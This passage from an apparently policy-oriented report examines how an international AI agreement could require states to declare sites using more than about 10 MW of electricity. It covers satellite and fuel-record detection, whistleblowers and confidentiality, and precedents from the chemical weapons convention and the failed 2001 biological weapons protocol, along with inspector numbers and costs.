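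A government that wants to cheat could order a state-owned utility to make its records match the government's declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten, who recommend combining power records with satellite images, treat the two as independent. They are independent when a private operator is hiding a site from its own government. If the government is hiding the site, the declaration and the utility's records both come from the government, and only the images are independent.

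The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Buying one image a year for each entry on a list of 10,000 would take more than three times as many. That seems affordable, especially since one image of an industrial district would cover several sites.

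Images would be most useful for spotting substations. An analyst could notice a large power supply and look it up on the list without having to recognize a data center. A supply the size of Hawesville's is very hard to overlook. A 10 MW site may draw its power from ordinary local lines through a couple of modest transformers, and analysts relying on images alone would miss many such sites. The method would probably work well at 100 MW and poorly near the lowest threshold that negotiators might choose, though nobody seems to have measured how well it works.

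An analyst can estimate a site's power use from its cooling equipment, as Epoch AI does by counting the fans and cooling units outside known data centers. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the true cooling capacity can be twice the estimate or half of it, depending on fan speed. An estimate of 10 MW could therefore mean anything from 5 to 20 MW, which is too imprecise to prove that a site is over the threshold but good enough to justify a visit. Epoch AI also says it can miss obscure data centers under 100 MW because no news report or database mentions them, even though these are American sites that nobody is hiding.

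Sites that generate their own power can be detected through fuel records. A 100 MW gas plant running around the clock burns about 600,000 cubic meters of gas a day, and a coal plant of that size burns about 1,000 tonnes of coal. Pipeline companies and railways record such quantities, and if the fuel is imported, the exporting country has records too. Epoch AI used permits for gas turbines to help estimate the size of a Meta data center in Ohio. It also found that xAI had put the first turbines for its Colossus 2 data center, in Memphis, across the state line in Mississippi. A declaration limited to the data center's site, or to one state, would not have connected the data center to those turbines.

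**Whistleblowers.** Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including spies, leaks and interviews by international inspectors, as usable in less than a year. Their value depends on how many people know about a site and how likely each is to report it. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 87%. At 0.1% each, it falls to 18%. The true figure for a state that punishes informants severely is unknown and may be below 0.1%. A treaty could require members to let inspectors interview staff in private and could promise informants protection abroad, though that protection would only help people who can leave.

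### Clymer's classifier and a hall inside a mill

The best public evidence on satellite searches is still Joshua Clymer's 2025 classifier, which missed all four data centers below 10 MW but none above that size. Koopmanschap and Barten list the four at 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, with the smallest labeled a small university cluster.

These results give little information about the size below which detection fails. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the limit could lie anywhere in that range, which includes the thresholds of 4 and 6 MW that an agreement might use. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A classifier that finds one in three small data centers would miss four in a row about 20% of the time.

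A data hall inside a working steel mill would be harder to identify at any size. The classifier's sample consisted of known data centers, most of them presumably in purpose-built buildings, where heavy cooling equipment stands out. A mill already has cooling towers, a substation and truck traffic. The label "steel mill" would also be correct for the image, since most of the site would still be a mill.

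Comparing images of a site over several years might work better than judging a single image, because a new row of chillers at a mill with no new furnace is odd even if the mill looks normal. Researchers could test this on lawful conversions. Before-and-after images of Hawesville will be available by 2028, but its data halls are new buildings, so they would be easier to detect than a hall inside an old potroom.

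False alarms would limit any such search. Suppose 10 of 10,000 listed sites contained hidden data halls, and a classifier found all 10 but also wrongly flagged 2% of the rest. Inspectors would have about 210 sites to visit, and about 200 of them would have no hidden hall. Inspectors could manage that many visits, but a flag would be a poor basis for an accusation, which is another reason to make the visits routine.

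### Gaps that remain

Power generated on site is the easiest gap to narrow. The threshold proposed earlier already counts generators, and states could also report sales of large turbines and engines, as they report exports under Article 2.a(ix). The rule is weakest in a country that produces its own fuel and builds its own generators, because every record would come from the government under suspicion.

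Capacity spread over many small sites is harder to detect, since each site can legally stay off the list until someone shows that the sites work together. Sites joined by a fast data link are added up and must be declared as a group, but inspectors have to know about the link. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* relies partly on inspections, both random and prompted by suspicion, and notes that evidence at one site could lead inspectors to the whole network. It concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret.

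Random visits would not reliably find chips divided among sites too small to be declared. A hundred thousand H100s in clusters of 5,000 would fill 20 sites. If inspectors visited 2% of all sites of that size each year, they would have a 33% chance of reaching at least one of the 20. Dividing the chips among 200 sites would raise the chance to 98%. But there may be tens of thousands of ordinary customers that size, and 2% of 50,000 is 1,000 visits a year. Inspectors would also need a customer list from the utilities, because the declaration would not include sites this small. Counting the chips is a better use of money than lowering the threshold to cover these sites.

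The declaration rule should apply whoever owns a site, including the military. A base or arsenal above the threshold would appear on the list with its location and connection capacity, and inspectors could measure the supply at the perimeter before asking to see anything inside. Even this would be contentious. The United States' Additional Protocol lets it exclude activities of direct national security significance. In Iran, the IAEA asked in early 2012 to see a building at the Parchin military complex and did not get there until September 2015, after satellite images had shown extensive work around it. With a delay of three years, a training run would be over before inspectors arrived. A legitimate military computing center could remain closed to inspectors indefinitely, so they would know how much power it could draw but not what it computed.

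States outside the agreement would have no duty to declare anything. Other governments could still map their larger substations from satellite images, but could not visit them. The agreement can affect these states only through its members. Scher and colleagues would have members restrict exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-members, and deny them remote use of members' data centers. That would slow a country that depends on imports, but would do little about chips already there or about a non-member able to make its own. A member could also try to host its own chips in a non-member state. Members should therefore have to declare any large site that they or their companies own, finance or use abroad. Intelligence services would still have to find any site that a foreign partner did not disclose.

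## Secrecy, cost and the willingness of states to accept the rule

Governments might refuse universal declaration even if they expected it to work. They would have to tell rivals where their largest electricity consumers are, open factories that have nothing to do with AI, and pay for the inspectors. Most governments accepted similar demands for chemical weapons, though the United States added its own conditions. Talks on a comparable system for biological weapons collapsed in 2001.

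### A list that an attacker could use

A register of every site above 10 MW would show an enemy where to find a country's smelters, chip factories and arms plants, and how much power each needs. Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid since 2022 show why a government might worry. Soviet engineers built much of that grid, so Russia already knew it well.

An attacker could find most of the larger sites without the register, because their substations and transmission lines appear in satellite images. But the entries proposed earlier would include details that the images don't show, such as how long a plant's own generators could keep it running. An agreement could restrict those details to inspectors, so that other governments would not see them.

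The Chemical Weapons Convention does not go that far. Under OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the Secretariat routinely passes each member's declarations to the others, so that every government can judge whether the rest are complying. For large electricity consumers, a split like this would reveal less:

| Item | What other members see | What inspectors see |
|---|---|---|
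| Location | Exact for civilian sites, province only for military ones | Exact for all sites |
| Connection capacity | A band, such as 50 to 100 MW | The figure in MW |
| Annual energy and output | Nothing | Exact figures |
| Generators | Nothing | Capacity and yearly output |
| Computing equipment | None, or a band | Power and type |
| Electrical drawings | Nothing | Read at the site and locked up there |

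The last row follows the annex, which lets a plant keep photographs and plans locked on its own premises. Other governments could still compare the civilian list with satellite images, but they would have to trust the inspectorate to check that a smelter's electricity use matches its metal output.

A more cautious government could hand over a sealed list. It would add a random number to each entry, use a function to turn the result into a short code, and give the inspectorate only the codes. It could not change an entry later, because the code would no longer match. If an analyst noticed a large substation in an image, inspectors would name the place, and the government would have to reveal the matching entry or admit that there was none. Physicists have suggested similar schemes for lists of nuclear warheads. With a sealed list, though, inspectors could not direct visits to the riskiest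 sites without knowing something about each one, so the government would have to attach at least a size band to every code.

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, even though they have fought each other in that time. Their agreement also forbids attacks on the listed sites. An AI agreement could include the same ban, though a government would have the least reason to rely on it in a major war.

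### Trade secrets and military production

A competitor who knew a smelter's electricity use and output could calculate its efficiency and, with its power price, estimate much of its production cost. Electricity use that rose each month at an arms plant might reveal preparations for war. An AI company that had to declare a planned change of use would reveal an expansion before it wanted to.

The chemical convention limits this risk by requiring little information. On the form described in the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), the authority has already answered seven of the twelve questions for the company, and most of the rest need only a count or a range. The company also chooses one of four grades of secrecy, from "Not Restricted" to "Highly Protected", and the guidance tells it to choose the lowest suitable one. Even "Not Restricted" information stays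 private until the company agrees to its release. OPCW (2008) advises officials to grade information by the damage its disclosure could do and the advantage it could give a particular person or state.

Inspectors would need exact figures for a smelter's power use, because a declared range such as "100 to 500 MW" would be too wide to reveal a 24 MW cluster of chips. The inspectorate would therefore hold more sensitive information than the OPCW does about an ordinary chemical plant.

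The annex requires staff to sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about it. During a visit, the host can point out equipment and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the treaty. Inspectors may not record unrelated things they see, and their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The Director-General can waive the immunity of someone who commits a serious breach, but the annex exempts the OPCW itself from liability.

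These rules have not prevented every breach. In 2019 someone leaked an internal engineering assessment of the 2018 attack at Douma, Syria, and OPCW investigators concluded the next year that two former inspectors had broken confidentiality. In 2018 the Dutch government expelled four Russian intelligence officers caught trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked nearby. Neither case involved a company's trade secrets, and no loss of trade secrets through a chemical inspector seems to have become public. But a company might prefer to keep such a loss quiet, and a worldwide register of power supplies would be a more attractive target for spies than a list of solvent makers.

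### The conditions the United States set in 1998

The United States ratified the chemical convention in 1997, and Congress then limited inspections on U.S. territory through the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. The act bars sending samples that inspectors collect in the United States to laboratories abroad. Under Section 307, "the President may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The U.S. Code's *National security exception* (2019) has the same wording, so the power was still in force two decades later.

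American supporters of the treaty disliked both provisions. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), they thought that blocking a challenge inspection would violate a basic premise of the treaty, and feared that other countries would copy the limits. They had hoped to revise the bill in a conference between the House and the Senate, but Congress instead put it unamended into a large spending law.

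If Congress treated an AI agreement the same way, a president could keep inspectors out of a converted smelter, and China could claim the same right. If the data from a sealed power recorder, the counterpart of a chemical sample, could not leave the country, foreign analysts would have to study it there, perhaps on equipment the host had supplied. The agreement could reduce the damage by requiring inspectors to report every refusal as a finding and letting them measure the site's electricity supply from outside the fence.

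Congress also decided for itself what companies had to report, and it exempted any mixture with less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical. A legislature could just as easily narrow an AI agreement by redefining which megawatts count toward the threshold.

Other parts of the act would help universal declaration. An American owner may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and officials then need a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge must promptly issue one if officials show, among other things, that the site has a duty to report and that the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedures. For a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Under similar rules for AI, inspectors could visit a declared smelter without any evidence against it, but a satellite image of an unexplained cooling tower might not be enough to get a warrant for an undeclared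 site.

The act also protects companies from side effects of an inspection. An FBI agent accompanies each team, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, so a company need not fear that the visit will lead to a fine for an unrelated violation. Inspectors generally cannot see prices, sales, personnel files or research data. An official who leaks confidential company information can go to prison for up to five years.

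A company that loses a trade secret can sue the United States, which cannot claim sovereign immunity. Once the company makes a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. If the government loses, it must impose sanctions for at least ten years on the foreign inspector responsible and on any foreign company that knowingly helped to disclose the secret. The annex does not give American companies this remedy.

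The fines would need updating. A company that refuses inspectors faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, but renting out 10,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour brings in $480,000 a day. The act also allows up to a year in prison for a knowing violation, which might deter executives more.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. By 2001 their working draft had about 1,400 bracketed passages, many of them marking disagreements. On March 30 of that year the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, offered a 210-page compromise. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen 2001) describes it in detail.

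Under Tóth's rules for biodefense, a state would have to declare any site that studied how microbes cause disease, how toxins work or how germs spread through the air, if the work took 15 person-years or employed more than 15 people. If the state had fewer than ten such sites, it could declare only the largest ones, which together did 80% of the work. A state with no site above those limits would declare any with more than two people or two person-years. Some delegations feared that the rules would treat countries unequally, since a country with a big program could leave out a ten-person laboratory that a small country would have to report. Other categories of declaration covered work with listed dangerous agents.

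Staff of a new organization would visit randomly chosen declared sites. The host would decide how much they could see, and their report could not mention any request the host had refused. If a state seemed to have left out a site, that state could choose between informal consultation and a formal procedure. The formal procedure would allow 30 days for a written answer, followed by meetings and then a suggestion that the state volunteer a visit. If the state did not offer one within 21 days, the case would go to an executive council, which would need a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus. These steps could take more than seven weeks, while a site with Hawesville's full supply could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 30 days.

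The European Union wanted mandatory visits, including to undeclared sites. China and Iran preferred consultation. They and several other developing countries also wanted to replace the Australia Group, an arrangement through which mainly Western governments coordinate export controls, with rules made by all members. The United States had long tried to limit what it would declare about biodefense and barely spoke in the spring session.

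American drug companies accepted yearly declarations and challenge investigations, but opposed regular visits and clarification visits. Their distrust had grown after a badly handled visit to a Pfizer site in 1994. Brown (2021), a US Commerce Department official, quoted the heads of two trade associations, who called clarification visits "low-threshold challenge inspections" that would endanger research and business. Woollett of the drug industry's association told Seachrist, a reporter for the trade news service BioWorld, that regular visits would invite industrial espionage and find little, because a plant could destroy the evidence within hours. She added that breweries and large cheese-makers could also make biological weapons. Seachrist reported in another article that companies also objected to declaring their exact number of fermenters, because the number could change from day to day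 and a wrong figure might bring inspectors.

On July 25, 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley told the negotiators that the United States could not support the draft Biological Weapons Protocol, even with changes. The International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would “Not Achieve its Objectives”* (2001) reproduces his speech. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and said the list would keep changing. The declared sites would be a nearly random sample of such facilities, he argued, and inspectors would visit a random selection of them, mostly in countries that nobody suspected. A cheating state could work in places too small to declare, but a list broad enough to prevent this would expose too much about American biodefense. He said visits might also reveal company secrets or lead to unfounded accusations.

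Mahley contrasted this with the chemical convention. He argued that economics limits the number of plants that make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and that those plants need recognizable equipment. Negotiators could therefore require what he called "universal declaration", and a recognizable plant missing from the list would raise questions. His reasoning supports a list of large electricity consumers. A 100 MW supply is costly, slow to build and visible from above, and a 10 MW threshold would probably cover about 10,000 sites worldwide. At 4 MW, the count would approach the numbers that Mahley thought unmanageable. Server racks would also be harder to hide than the evidence at a fermentation plant, which can be flushed down a drain.

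His other objections apply to electricity almost unchanged. Chips spread over sites below the threshold would escape the list. Inspectors would see places that governments want to keep secret, and a mistaken entry at an innocent mill could lead to accusations.

Officials and scholars disagreed about the American rejection of the BWC protocol. Two weeks before it, the former ambassador James Leonard told a House subcommittee that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its flaws (U.S. State Department, 2001). *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the rejection a huge mistake. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, reported a senior State Department official's statement that the American review had found 37 problems. An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger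 that the United States was the only country at the summer session that did not support the protocol. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, replied that it would have embraced the protocol.

The delegates could not even agree on a final report, because they disagreed over whether to blame the United States. But American support might not have saved the protocol, since the dispute over export controls was still far from settled in May.

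Some industry scientists later concluded that inspectors could monitor the ban without exposing trade or defense secrets. CSIS, a Washington research institute, brought together more than a dozen of them to plan trial inspections at company sites (CSIS 2004). Governments could test universal declaration the same way before negotiating it, by asking a few smelters and steel mills to host practice inspections. Operators would learn what a visit reveals, and inspectors would learn how long it takes to search a site for 10,000 chips.

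The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because the treaty restricts trade with countries outside it and companies feared losing exports. Smelter owners would have no such incentive unless negotiators created one.

### The burden on companies

Companies with no link to AI would do most of the reporting. The cost per company should be small if the form is short. If a first entry took 20 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, 10,000 sites would spend $20 million in total. If preparing for and hosting a visit took 200 hours at the same rate, 2,000 visits a year would cost another $40 million. These figures are guesses, and an old mine with poor electrical drawings could need far more time.

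Measured costs under the chemical convention would be a better guide. The 1998 act requires the President to report to Congress every year on what inspections cost American companies and on who claims to have lost trade secrets, but no total from these reports seems to be widely used. The act also lets the Defense Department help plants prepare for inspections, free for small businesses and for companies that make only ordinary organic chemicals above the thresholds. An AI agreement could offer the same help to small foundries and mines.

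### Inspectors and money

A visit to an ordinary chemical plant takes about 8 inspector-days. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, and they averaged roughly 33 days each on site in 2024. The rest of their time goes to travel, preparation, training and reports. Inspectors at smelters and mills might manage 80 days on site a year, since they would have no samples to analyze. The table is based on assumed totals of about 2,000 sites with a 100 MW threshold, 10,000 with a 10 MW threshold and 30,000 with a 4 MW threshold.

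| List and schedule | Visits a year | Inspectors at 33 days each | Inspectors at 80 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW, every site once in 5 years | 400 | about 100 | 40 |
| 10 MW, every site once in 5 years | 2,000 | about 480 | 200 |
| 10 MW, the riskiest 1,000 every year, the rest once in 10 years | 1,900 | about 460 | 190 |
| 10 MW, every site every year | 10,000 | about 2,400 | 1,000 |
| 4 MW, every site once in 5 years | 6,000 | about 1,450 | 600 |

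Risk weighting lets about the same number of inspectors visit the most suspicious sites every year. Visiting every site every year would take five times as many inspectors and still catch a 145-day run only about 40% of the time. Sealed recorders would be a better use of the money. If each cost $20,000 to install, equipping all 10,000 sites would be a one-time cost of $200 million.

The budgets of two existing inspectorates give a rough idea of the cost. The OPCW spends around €85 million a year, or about €850,000 per inspector, and 480 inspectors at that rate would cost about €410 million. The IAEA's regular budget for nuclear safeguards is around €160 million a year, or a little over €50,000 for each of its roughly 3,000 annual verification activities. At that rate, 2,000 visits would cost a little over €100 million. The OPCW figure is probably too high because its budget also pays for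 a laboratory and help to members. The IAEA figure may be too low if many of its activities are shorter than a search of a steel mill.

Even €400 million would be small compared with the roughly $10 billion TeraWulf expects the computing equipment at Hawesville to cost. Governments could charge the AI industry instead of smelters. Spread over the 30 GW of AI data centers that existed in late 2025, €400 million would be about €13 per kilowatt a year, or roughly 3% of the cost of their electricity at €50 per MWh.

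Recruitment may be harder than funding. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also warn that the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment already drives away experienced staff. But most visits to smelters and mills would need electrical and industrial engineers, who are easier to hire. Paying 30 AI specialists $500,000 each would cost the inspectorate about $11 million a year more than paying them ordinary inspectors' salaries.

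### Which states would give up most

China would probably have the longest list, perhaps half of the world's large consumers, and would receive the most visits if inspectors spread them evenly. It would also reveal more new information than the United States would. Hawesville's capacity, owner, tenant and electricity contract are in public filings, while a state-owned smelter in China may publish very little. Chinese officials could reasonably see the rule as a demand to match the openness that American law already requires of American companies. A yearly limit of 20 visits per country, as in the chemical convention, would ease that complaint, but inspectors would then need centuries to visit every site on China's list.

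The United States would reveal less about its factories and more about its government computing. The National Security Agency's data center in Utah reportedly has a supply of about 65 MW, so it would have to be declared under a 10 MW threshold, and China would want to know what is inside. Private companies with large AI data centers would also worry about their secrets, though any AI agreement would probably cover those sites even if smelters were exempt. Congress would almost certainly demand the same presidential right of refusal that it wrote into the 1998 act.

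Russia has several of the world's largest smelters and a closed arms industry, but far less advanced computing than China or the United States. It would have to open more sites than it could expect to learn about in return, so it would have little reason to accept the rule unless it feared American or Chinese AI enough to value the assurance the rule would give. Countries with secret nuclear or missile plants would face a similar problem, because they would have to declare any such plant above the electricity threshold, whatever it made.

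Countries such as Iceland, which has three large smelters and a small population, would give up little, because the smelters are already well known and officials could compile the list in days. But these countries would gain little directly from checking each other, so they might ask for something in return, such as access to AI chips or a share of the computing at supervised data centers. Some governments made a similar demand in the biological talks, where they wanted commitments on trade and technology in exchange for accepting inspections. Mahley said the demand perplexed him. China might ask for the end of American export controls on AI chips, much as it asked for the end of the Australia Group in 2001.
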